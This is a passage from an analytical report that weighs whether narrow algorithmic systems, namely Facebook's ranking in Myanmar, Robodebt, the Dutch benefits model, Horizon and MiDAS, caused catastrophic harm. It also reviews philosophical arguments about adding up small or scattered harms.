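Other documents describe the mechanism in general. Internal research from 2016, which mainly concerned Germany, found that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so because of Facebook's recommendations. In 2019, employees wrote that there was "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. These statements carry weight because the writers had data that outsiders lacked and were writing for colleagues, but they don't measure anything in Myanmar in 2017.

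In January 2018 Facebook revised its feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving much more weight to comments and reshares. Several internal documents connect that change with angrier content. Popular accounts often blame the violence on it, but it came more than four months after the army's campaign began.

| Feature or change | Date | Could it have affected events in August 2017? |
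|---|---|---|
| Feed sorted by popularity instead of time | 2009 | Yes |
| Autoplay and suggested videos | 2013–2014 | Yes |
| Suggested groups | By 2016 | Yes |
| Emoji reactions, including anger, worth five times as much as a like | 2017 | Possibly, depending on the month |
| "Meaningful social interactions" | January 2018 | No |

The case for amplification doesn't depend on the 2018 change, because Facebook had already been ranking posts by expected engagement for years. But estimates of how strongly the 2018 system favored angry posts don't apply to the earlier system, which may have favored them less.

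Ranking systems can also demote harmful posts if the company trains them to recognize such posts. By 2020 Facebook was demoting some false and hateful posts in English. In late 2017 its systems could detect little hate speech in Burmese, so they probably could demote little of it. A system that rewards engagement and cannot recognize incitement will rank incitement that draws engagement like any other popular post. Together with the document on Wirathu's video, this makes it very likely that Facebook amplified hatred of the Rohingya before and during the campaign, though by an unknown amount.

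### Did amplification increase the killing?

Facebook posts could have led to more deaths by persuading local civilians to join the attacks, making soldiers more willing to obey orders to kill, or convincing the army's commanders that the public would support them. The first route is the easiest to imagine, and according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the ICJ found that some civilians did attack the Rohingya together with the security forces. The court also found that Myanmar had failed in its obligation to prevent genocide because it made no attempt to stop them.

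Soldiers acting on orders carried out most of the campaign. The army had moved two light infantry divisions into Rakhine in the weeks before August 25, and the UN mission thought the nature and scale of the operations suggested that the army's leaders had planned them. During the campaign, General Min Aung Hlaing described the "Bengali problem", his term for the Rohingya, as an unfinished job. If he had already decided to expel them, he did not need to be persuaded by what Facebook recommended.

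The army's covert pages make it harder to tell whether hateful posts on Facebook contributed to the violence. The army used the pages to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and it also carried out attacks on them. A single aim, to get rid of the Rohingya, could explain both, so hateful posts and killings could have appeared together even if the posts had no effect. But the army presumably would not have paid hundreds of people to run fake pages if it had thought propaganda was useless.

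Earlier violence also shows that the army could drive out the Rohingya without Facebook. About 200,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh during an operation in 1978, and about 250,000 more fled in 1991 and 1992. In 2012, when only a few percent of the population was online, fighting between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine killed about 200 people and drove some 140,000 from their homes. The 2017 campaign killed more people than any of these episodes, and Facebook might have contributed to the increase. But the 2017 campaign also involved more troops and followed a larger attack by an armed group, either of which could explain the higher death toll.

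A smaller riot provides some evidence in the other direction. In July 2014 Wirathu shared on Facebook a false story that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman in Mandalay, the country's second-largest city. Crowds gathered and two people died. The violence subsided after the authorities blocked Facebook in the city, but they also imposed a curfew, so the block may not have been what ended it. The block also cut off everything on Facebook, including private messages and posts from friends, so the episode cannot show what ranking contributed.

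Private messages were also important in 2017. That September, chain messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, while similar ones warned Muslims about Buddhists. Users forwarded these messages to each other, so they spread without the feed's ranking. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, later cited this as a case in which its systems had detected a problem. Six organizations in Myanmar replied in an open letter that they had reported the messages themselves, and that Facebook had taken days to respond.

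UN investigators have been more cautious about causation than their most famous quotation suggests. In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar (Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018)). He was explaining how it had added to hostility and conflict among the public, not estimating how many deaths it had caused. In its report that August, the mission instead called social media's role "significant" and said that the extent to which posts had led to real violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". Amnesty International quotes that recommendation to introduce its own investigation.

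Amnesty's investigation only partly fills that gap. It makes a good case that Facebook (now Meta) ignored warnings and that its systems raised the risk of violence. Amnesty also concludes that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm, but this is a judgment about responsibility under human rights standards. It isn't based on comparing places or people with more and less exposure.

### Tests in other countries

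Economists have made such comparisons in Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees there between 2015 and early 2017. They compared municipalities that were similar except in how many residents used the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. In weeks when the page carried more posts about refugees, attacks rose more in municipalities with more users. This link largely disappeared during local internet failures and nationwide Facebook outages, which were probably unrelated to refugees.

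The outages make the study good evidence that Facebook increased violence, but the size of the effect is less certain. News coverage of an early version reported about 50% more attacks where Facebook use was one standard deviation above average, but other economists objected that the analysis didn't support such a simple reading. The study also measured the effect of the whole platform, because an outage removes both the posts and the ranking.

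In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that wider use of VK, Russia's largest social network, led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. Nationalist feeling was also strong in Myanmar in 2017, so the finding makes it more plausible that Facebook contributed to the violence there. It also suggests that Facebook mostly activated existing hatred.

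Propaganda can increase killing without any recommender system. David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) that broadcasts by the radio station RTLM accounted for about 10% of participation in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. He compared villages that could receive the station with nearby villages where hills blocked the signal. His estimate supports the idea that spreading hatred can cost lives, but it also shows that Facebook could have done great harm in Myanmar by hosting propaganda, even if it had shown posts in chronological order. Civilians did much more of the killing in Rwanda than in Myanmar, so propaganda would have had more opportunity to affect the violence there.

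Experiments that change only the ranking come closer to testing amplification. In one of the largest, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) recruited about 23,000 consenting American Facebook users and switched some of them to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. Those users saw less uncivil content, which suggests the ranking had been promoting it. They also saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so the ranking had been showing them less of both. The change had no detectable effect on polarization or other key political attitudes.

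This result is weak evidence about Myanmar, though it is often cited as evidence that algorithms don't matter much. The participants were adults with many other sources of news, in a country where Facebook invested heavily in moderation. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the company had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so its normal ranking might have done worse in the comparison. Changing one person's feed also leaves the feeds of their friends and neighbors unchanged, so this kind of experiment can miss effects that depend on a whole community seeing the same rumor.

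More recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found effects. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for about 800 users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the ranking chose, 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after seeing the ranked posts.

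Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts without needing the platform's permission. For 10 days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, they moved posts hostile to political opponents or democratic norms up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. This shifted participants' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to the average change among Americans over roughly three years.

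Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on some political issues to the right, but switching it off did not move them back, apparently because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Hostility between supporters of different parties did not change measurably. If such effects on opinion generally last, short experiments that turn algorithmic ranking off will underestimate the effects of years of ranking.

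Ranking can increase exposure to hostility, and that exposure can change how people feel about another group, at least slightly. No experiment has tested whether ranking increases violence, and no ethics committee would approve one that risked causing it. A two-point shift in how people rate another group might have no effect on the number of killings, or a large effect in a place where a few more angry people are enough to form a mob.

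### What the courts have and have not settled

Two sets of court cases bear on this question but may not answer it. Rohingya refugees sued Meta in the United States, and The Gambia accused Myanmar at the International Court of Justice of violating the Genocide Convention.

The American suit targeted the algorithms directly. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reports that a refugee filed it in 2021, having fled after the military detained her father in 2012, and that a second plaintiff joined later. They argued that Facebook's promotion of hate speech had been "a substantial cause" of the genocide, as quoted in the Lemkin Institute's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta*.

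The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the case on April 28, 2026, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post (Bloomberg Law, *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026)). The lower court had dismissed the case without relying on Section 230 (Goldman, *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*). The plaintiffs also failed to persuade the court to apply foreign law instead of Section 230 (Internet Cases, *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*).

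Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, report that some of the judges were uneasy about the result and wrote separate opinions questioning whether the immunity should cover algorithmic recommendations. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that the circuit's broad reading of the law protects conduct far removed from traditional publishing. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta was opposing the request in June, according to Curley (2026), in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

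The courts dismissed the suit before a trial, so nobody had to prove or disprove that the algorithms caused anything. A trial would have been valuable mainly because the plaintiffs could have demanded Facebook's internal data. But it might have revealed little about the violence in 2017, since the plaintiffs' claims concerned attacks in the early 2010s and the ranking system Facebook introduced in 2009.

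The ICJ case ended on November 19, 2026, when the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. It was the first time the court had held a state responsible for genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The judgment is final (Human Rights Watch, *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026). Myanmar's government called it unfair and a "great disappointment" (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026).

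The Gambia used the IIMM's analysis to argue that the military had deliberately produced and spread hate speech on Facebook, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has a section on the "Facebook military network", and lists anti-Rohingya hate speech among the factors relevant to whether Myanmar intended genocide. The court used the posts as evidence of what the army wanted. It did not need to decide whether they also caused people to kill in order to find that Myanmar had committed genocide.

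The court came closest to the question when it considered incitement. It held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Such incitement is a narrow legal category that excludes a great deal of hate speech, so the army's posts may still have done harm. But the judgment does not prove that Facebook posts drove civilians to kill. Meta was not a party to the case, so the court could not rule on its liability.

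The Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) described the atrocities as a reminder of what happens when digital platforms fail to prevent organized hate. The evidence supports that criticism of Facebook's moderation, but only a weaker conclusion about its ranking of content.

### How much can be attributed to the recommender systems?

Estimating how many people died because of the recommender systems would require three numbers: how much ranking increased exposure to incitement, how much that exposure increased people's willingness to take part in or support the violence, and how much the extra willingness increased the killing. None of them exists for Myanmar. Facebook may be able to supply the first, since it said in 2018 that it was preserving data from the accounts and pages it had removed. The other two would be hard to recover even with the company's full cooperation.

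Even a very small contribution would matter, given the scale of the violence. If amplification accounted for 1% of 10,000 deaths, that would be 100 deaths. But without an estimate, it isn't justified to assume 1% or any other share.

Facebook's recommender systems very probably increased the audience for hatred of the Rohingya, which probably made the public more hostile to them and more tolerant of the army's campaign. The evidence does not support a stronger causal claim, though the systems may also have led some civilians to join the attacks. The army planned and led the campaign, and would probably have carried it out even if Facebook had shown every post in chronological order.

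## Were the algorithms to blame, and are these the systems the claim is about?

Myanmar's generals planned the attacks on the Rohingya, Australian ministers and officials approved Robodebt, and Dutch judges upheld the rule that turned small mistakes into large debts. A defender of narrow systems could therefore say that people and policies caused the harm in all three cases, or that the software was too simple to count as AI. If either defense works, the cases don't bear on the no-catastrophe claim, however much harm they involved.

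### The dispute over Robodebt

Most of the published argument about blame concerns Robodebt. In *Debt by design*, Whiteford (2021) blames the policy itself and notes that the new computer systems "did not fail". Australia had been matching tax and benefit records since 1991 without comparable trouble. In his view, Robodebt was different because the government deliberately weakened the checks on whether a mismatch was a real overpayment. He calls the scheme intentional, partly because officials had told the minister by March 2017 that a third of the debts fell to zero when someone reassessed them.

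In *A failure of artificial intelligence*, Graycar and Masters also blame the bureaucracy. They think blaming the machine ignores the principle of "garbage in, garbage out", since the computers did the calculations officials had given them. They quote Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher in Adelaide, who said the problem was "the policy, not the technology". In *Bureaucratic bastardry* (2022), Graycar and Masters call the policy malign and analyze it as a case of organizational evil. But they found no evidence of evil intent at the outset in their earlier article, so they disagree with Whiteford about motive.

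A 2025 article by Paul Henman, a sociologist at the University of Queensland, is subtitled "why Robodebt was not a techno-failure" (listed in the university's *Professor Paul Henman*). One can reject that label and still think the software mattered. In an earlier paper, *The computer says 'DEBT'*, Henman described algorithms as "both technical and social" and explained in detail how Robodebt's algorithm had changed the way Centrelink, the benefits agency, worked.

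Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024), in *Robodebt*, blame both people and software for the scheme's failure. The calculation was defective, and the agency acknowledged in its operating instructions that averaging caused difficulties when someone had worked for only part of a year. But the defect persisted because executives wanted to save money, lawyers and oversight bodies failed to stop them, and IT professionals seem to have had little say. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, similarly blames "the algorithm and policies". The Royal Commission was harsher on ministers and officials than any of these writers, yet it found that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm" (IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

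Much of this disagreement is about who deserves blame, but the no-catastrophe claim is about what narrow systems have caused. Software can cause harm even though it can't be guilty of it. When an airline skips maintenance and a plane crashes, investigators blame the airline, but the crash still counts in the safety record of aircraft. If harm didn't count whenever people could have prevented it, Chernobyl wouldn't count against nuclear power, because mistakes by the reactor's designers and operators led to it.

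A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. The software might have been present without making much difference, like the brand of typewriter on which an official wrote an unlawful order. Three questions help to test this:

1. Would the harm have happened without the software?
2. Would it have been as large?
3. Did automation remove a check that used to stop errors?

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

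Some of Robodebt's harm would have happened without an algorithm. Before the online system was ready, the department spent a year applying the same method by hand, and according to Clarke and colleagues it investigated 100,000 discrepancies this way. Officials could average a person's income by dividing it by 26 without a computer, and a debt based on that average was just as unlawful when a person calculated it.

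Without the algorithms, the Dutch scandal would still have happened, because the strict recovery rule, not the risk-scoring model, made the debts so large. Myanmar's army would probably have carried out its campaign too.

The objection is strong here only because the question is whether the algorithms were strictly necessary for the harm, and few technologies meet that standard. Machine guns made a difference, for example, even though people killed each other in large numbers before they had them.

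### Would it have been as large?

Robodebt almost certainly could not have reached its scale without automation. The department expected its reviews to rise from 20,000 a year to 783,000, more than its existing staff could have done manually. It eventually raised about 794,000 debts, including some that did not rely on averaging.

The scheme lasted about 4.4 years. At the pace of the manual year, officials would have completed roughly 440,000 reviews in that time. Even if every review had led to a debt, that would be only about 55% of the actual number of debts. At the older pace, they would have completed about 88,000 reviews.

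| Pace of review | Reviews in 4.4 years | Share of the 794,000 debts, if every review led to one |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 a year, as before Robodebt | 88,000 | 11% |
| 100,000 a year, as in the manual year | 440,000 | 55% |

The scheme's main attraction was that it would raise a great deal of money with little labor. A determined government could have hired more reviewers, but each hire would have reduced the forecast savings.

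In Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023), Van den Hengel said that automating human decisions "magnifies their impact, but they remain human decisions". Both parts are true, and the magnified impact is enough to make the software a cause of most of the harm. Stewart (2026) also points out in *Beyond Explanation* that algorithms make identical decisions across thousands of cases. A mistaken formula makes the same mistake every time it runs, whereas a hundred officials who misunderstand the law will misunderstand it in different ways, and some will get it right by accident.

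The Dutch risk-scoring model made a smaller difference, since it probably selected only a minority of the victims and had no effect on the size of each family's debt. In Myanmar, nobody knows whether Facebook's ranking increased the number of deaths.

### Did automation remove a check?

Before Robodebt, officials could ask employers for payment records, and the Amato case shows how much that check mattered. The department claimed more than A$3,200 from a former student. It gathered information from her employers only after she sued, and then reduced the debt to A$1.48. Whiteford adds that the department had underpaid her by A$480.

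Henman reports that the department directed its staff not to intervene even when they suspected a debt was wrong. The system also ignored evidence of income already in Centrelink's files. Clarke and colleagues argue that if staff had been cross-checking the notices, the volume would have been obvious inside the agency and would very likely have led to a review. The manual year somewhat weakens this argument, since the officials who applied the method to 100,000 cases didn't manage to stop it. Still, a person checking a file could at least notice when an individual debt made no sense.

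Removing the check was part of automating the system, since nobody could have sent 20,000 notifications a week while an official examined each one. It therefore seems fair to count the removal against the software, even though people made the decision.

The Dutch model weakened officials' checks on applications but didn't remove them. Officials who didn't know why an application had scored highly couldn't tell whether there was good reason to suspect it, and parents couldn't see the reasons either. Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions suggests how much access to such information can matter. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it doesn't show that access would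 have won the other ten cases.

Facebook's ranking algorithm replaced a feed sorted by time, so it did not take over a human editor's job. The missing check in Myanmar was human moderation, because Facebook had never hired enough moderators who could read Burmese.

The argument that people rather than algorithms caused the harm therefore fails for Robodebt, where automation multiplied the number of debts and depended on dropping the check that had caught false ones. It mostly holds for the Dutch scandal, where the model was one of several causes. It is probably right about the campaign in Myanmar as a whole, though ranking may still have added to the violence.

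### Horizon and MiDAS

Two other scandals help to separate defective software from defective policy. In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Robodebt's software did the calculation its owners wanted, but Horizon had bugs that made branch accounts appear to be short of money. One bug, found in 2015, could record a transfer several times if the screen froze and the user kept pressing Enter. At a branch in Scotland, a transfer of £8,000 was recorded four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000.

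The Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran its branches pay for shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

Without Horizon's bugs, there would have been no false shortfalls, so the software is more clearly to blame here than in any of the three main cases. But the prison sentences also required managers who insisted the system was reliable, lawyers who withheld evidence that it wasn't, and courts that presumed a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise. An accounting program can only do harm through people who act on its output, so excluding Horizon because people were involved would exclude every accounting program.

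Michigan's MiDAS system, which the state used to detect unemployment benefit fraud, provides better evidence about human checks. From October 2013 to August 2015, it compared claimants' records with employers' records and could issue a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing it. Claimants then faced penalties of up to four times the amount in dispute. The state later reviewed its findings from this period:

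| How the system reached the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If the automatic findings had been wrong only as often as those involving staff, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false accusations. The missing staff check may account for more or fewer than that, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even the findings involving staff were wrong 44% of the time, which shows that a person in the process is a poor safeguard if they mostly go along with the system.

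### Is dividing by 26 artificial intelligence?

Even if software caused much of Robodebt's harm, it may not be the kind of software the claim is about. Whiteford writes that dividing an annual income by 26 "scarcely qualifies as an algorithm", much less as machine learning. An expert quoted in GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* said that income averaging "has nothing to do with AI". The Royal Commission's description supports them, since it called the automation a system of business rules that could not depart from specific, defined actions (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

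Robodebt doesn't clearly count as AI even under a broader definition. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) counts knowledge-based systems, which reason from explicit facts and rules, as AI alongside machine learning. But such systems keep their knowledge separate from a general procedure for drawing conclusions, so that the procedure can work on other subjects. Robodebt's fixed formula for averaging income probably doesn't fit that description. Horizon, an accounting program, would fit it even less well.

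The Dutch model and Facebook's recommender systems did learn from data, so this defense doesn't exclude them. They differ a lot in other ways, as their ratings on Aguirre's three properties show. Aguirre hasn't rated these systems himself, and some of the ratings are debatable.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Medium | Very low | Very low |
| Dutch risk-scoring model | Low | Very low | Probably low |
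| Facebook's recommender systems | High | Low | High at predicting engagement |

Robodebt's autonomy is the hardest to rate, and "medium" is a compromise. Once started, the process could go from a mismatch to a debt, and on to recovery, without any official making a decision, which fits Aguirre's idea of completing many steps with little oversight. But simple machines such as washing machines also do that, and Robodebt couldn't adapt to anything its designers had not anticipated. Its intelligence was very low because an ordinary compliance officer with a payslip could do the job better.

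The Dutch model had little autonomy, since it selected applications for officials to examine and the officials decided how to treat the parents. However, it approved low-risk applications automatically, and according to Amnesty International, its selections led directly to suspended payments. It could only score benefit applications. There is little public evidence that it found errors as well as an experienced official would, and its reliance on citizenship suggests that it did not.

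Facebook's systems ranked posts for millions of people in Myanmar without anyone approving the result, and they adjusted to what users did next. No human editor could have predicted so many individual reactions so well. However, Facebook's software could barely recognize hate speech in Burmese, so the systems rate as highly capable only at holding people's attention. The ranking systems had low generality because they only chose and ordered content, though that content could be about anything.

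These ratings make it hard to pick a single decisive case. The software's contribution is clearest in Robodebt, which is the least like AI. Facebook's systems are the most like AI, but their contribution to the violence is the hardest to establish.

None of the three systems is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, so a ban on systems that combine all three properties would not cover them. That is a reason to consider Robodebt even if it isn't AI. A rule that permits everything below some level of capability also permits the simplest software, so its defenders can't dismiss harm from that software when assessing what the rule allows. They could reply that nobody proposed restricting arithmetic, and that welfare and administrative law should deal with its misuse. This is a good argument about which law should apply, but it doesn't depend on the software having a clean safety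 record.

### What happens to the record if simple software is left out?

Excluding simple software from the record of narrow AI removes Robodebt, but it also removes every simple program that has worked well. Governments and businesses have used computers since the 1950s, mostly to calculate wages, taxes and benefits by fixed rules. Anyone who says that narrow systems have been safe for decades is probably relying on this experience. They can't count payroll programs as evidence that narrow AI is safe and then say that Robodebt wasn't AI.

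Where someone draws the line affects both sides of the record:

| What counts as a narrow system | Harmful cases that count | Examples of safe use that count |
|---|---|---|
| Any software that makes or informs decisions | Robodebt, Horizon, MiDAS, the Dutch model, Facebook | Payroll, tax calculation, timetabling |
| Only software that learns from data | The Dutch model, Facebook | Spam filters, much credit scoring |
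| Only software that matches experts at its task | Facebook, at predicting engagement | Chess programs, AlphaFold |

The loss of evidence can be large, because a record of no catastrophes over fewer systems is compatible with a higher rate of catastrophe. Suppose there have been 10,000 narrow systems, of which 9,500 followed fixed rules and 500 learned from data. If none of the 10,000 had caused a catastrophe, we could infer with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03% per system. With only the 500 to count, that upper bound would be about 0.6%, 20 times as high.

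The numbers are invented, and real systems aren't independent, but the effect would go in the same direction regardless. A narrower definition makes a clean record easier to claim and less informative. The most capable systems also tend to be the newest, so a definition limited to them leaves the shortest record, and slow harms may not have had time to appear in it.

### Does harm from crude software say anything about capable software?

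A more careful defender could accept that exclusion works in both directions and argue only that we can learn little from Robodebt about capable systems, because they would fail differently if they failed at all. This is partly true. Henman notes that a more sophisticated algorithm could have recognized two names for the same employer instead of counting one job twice. Better software might also have flagged that a student who worked only in the summer probably didn't earn the same amount every fortnight.

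But better software would not have fixed the main problem, which was that officials chose an unlawful method and ignored the lawyers who objected. A more capable system would have let them apply the same policy with fewer clerical errors to expose it. The expert in GovTech Review said that with AI "we'd never have had Robodebt", because an AI has no ideology and would not have come up with such a scheme, but the software didn't come up with it in 2015 either. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compared the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee. The comparison fits the missed payslips and duplicated employers, but a well-qualified employee with the same instructions would still have demanded money that people didn't owe.

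Some problems may also get worse as software improves. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, observe that algorithms that learn from data behave less predictably than ones people program by hand. Clarke and colleagues stress that Robodebt's method was easy to understand, and argue that opaque systems leave more room for harm and make it easier for those responsible to avoid consequences. Simple arithmetic could show what was wrong with averaging, and critics showed it within months of the full launch, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years. It was much harder for outsiders to see that the Dutch model used citizenship.

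Robodebt's software was crude, so the case is poor evidence of how often capable software will make mistakes, or of what kind. It is much better evidence of how an institution behaves when software makes the institution's mistakes easy to repeat and the people who suffer them have little power, because that behavior did not depend on the software being crude.

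## Can slow or scattered harms add up to a catastrophe?

People may hesitate to call scattered or slow harms catastrophes, but for different reasons. A program that sends out 50,000 false debts in one night does scattered harm quickly, and people may doubt that losses to different people add up to one large loss. A chemical tank that leaks into one village's well for 30 years does slow harm in one place, and people may feel that a catastrophe has to be an event with a beginning and an end.

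### Small contributions to a severe harm

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Every day, each torturer turns his victim's switch a thousand times. No single turn changes the victim's pain enough to notice, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

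Parfit thinks these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as they used to, and he rejects the idea that an effect nobody can notice cannot matter morally. He imagines a thousand people each pouring a pint of water into a cart for a thousand wounded men to share. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. If this is too little to notice and therefore cannot make anyone's thirst less bad, then the men are no better off with 101 pints in the cart than with 100, no better off with 102 than with 101, and so on up to 1,000. A whole pint each would then relieve their thirst no more than a tenth of a pint each, which is absurd.

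Parfit is less sure how to explain what each torturer does wrong. Perhaps each adds a little pain to a thousand people, as much in total as he used to inflict on one, or perhaps each is guilty because he belongs to a group that together causes severe pain. To separate these explanations, Parfit imagines a morning when only one torturer turns up, finds the victims already in pain from natural causes, and presses his button once. On the first explanation he acts as wrongly as ever, but many people think he does nothing wrong. Parfit is inclined to condemn him, but still recommends relying on what the group does together, because more people can accept that explanation.

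In the Harmless Torturers case, each contribution is tiny but every victim suffers severely, so we can see that the outcome is terrible without adding one person's pain to another's. The same is true of Parfit's fishermen, who each take slightly too many fish from a shared lake. Each fisherman's extra catch barely affects any of the others, but after a few seasons none of them can feed their children.

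A recommender system's decision to show one hateful post to one user contributes very little to any harm that follows. If enough such decisions combined to cause an attack, the fact that each was trivial would not be a defense. But someone would still have to show that they did combine to cause it, and that evidence is missing for Myanmar.

### Can small harms to many people outweigh a large harm to one?

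A different problem arises when the harm to each victim is small too. The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought the station should free him at once, however many people were watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that this conviction was common.

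Scanlon based his answer on contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person may object only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and each viewer can object to missing 15 minutes of football. No viewer's complaint is as serious as Jones's, and the complaints of a million viewers can't be added together to outweigh his.

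This reasoning has awkward results when the harms are equal or nearly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lifeguard who can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, with five swimmers on one and a single swimmer on the other. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to drown, so on this theory it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Another example, adapted from Parfit, is a choice between one person suffering agony for 100 years and a million people each suffering it for one day less. Comparing people one at a time favors sparing the one, although each of the million would suffer almost as much.

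In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms and argues that enough mild headaches would be worse than a death. It is hard to believe that one sprained ankle is worse than any number of headaches, or that one broken ankle is worse than any number of sprains. If enough of a slightly lesser misfortune can always outweigh a worse one, a chain of comparisons leads from death down to mild headaches. In a short version of the chain, one death is less bad than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are less bad than ten billion mild headaches, so one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches.

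Someone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a step in the argument. One option is to say that death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes, which implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. Another is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Norcross illustrates the problem with this option using a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. On this view, each choice is worse than one of the others, so the driver has no acceptable option.

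The general argument also has a gap. Even if every misfortune can be outweighed by enough cases of some lesser one, the steps might keep shrinking and never reach headaches, just as the sequence 2, 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on never reaches 1. Norcross can reply by naming the steps, as he does with ankles and legs, and asking which one the critic rejects.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) gives a second argument, based on risk. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of dying, five of them will die on average, so it would be better for one person to die than for all five million to face that risk. But most people would accept a risk that small to avoid a day-long headache, for instance by driving to a pharmacy. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million such headaches. The argument's weak point is that people who drive to the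 pharmacy take the risk for their own benefit, whereas the one person would be harmed for the benefit of others.

### Adding up only the harms that are close enough

Many philosophers want a position between these two. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposes a principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, to explain two common judgments. The first is that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. The second is that we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm.

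*On Limited Aggregation* sets out rules for deciding whom to help. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it. We should add up the relevant claims on each side, giving stronger ones more weight, and help the side with the greater total.

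Suppose engineers can fix only one of two faults in a city's computer systems. On an invented scale, a death scores 1,000, losing a home scores 100 and a ten-minute delay scores 0.01. Suppose also that a harm is relevant if it is at least 5% as serious as the worst harm from the other fault.

| Choice | Add up everything | Compare people one at a time | Add up only relevant harms |
|---|---|---|---|
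| One death, or 20 lost homes | Save the homes (2,000 against 1,000) | Prevent the death | Save the homes, since each is 10% as serious as the death |
| One death, or a million ten-minute delays | Prevent the delays (10,000 against 1,000) | Prevent the death | Prevent the death, since each delay is only 0.001% as serious |

The last column matches what most people would probably say, but the result depends on the cutoff. If the cutoff were 15% instead of 5%, no number of homes could outweigh the death.

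Another objection to limited aggregation, from Joe Horton, is that every version of it has one of two strange results. In some versions, a losing group can overtake a winning one even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims. In others, combining two winning groups, and the two groups they beat, can reverse the result, so judging two towns together could give the opposite answer to judging them separately. Hart argues in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that this dilemma isn't fatal. It is still a reason to be cautious about any precise total that this method produces.

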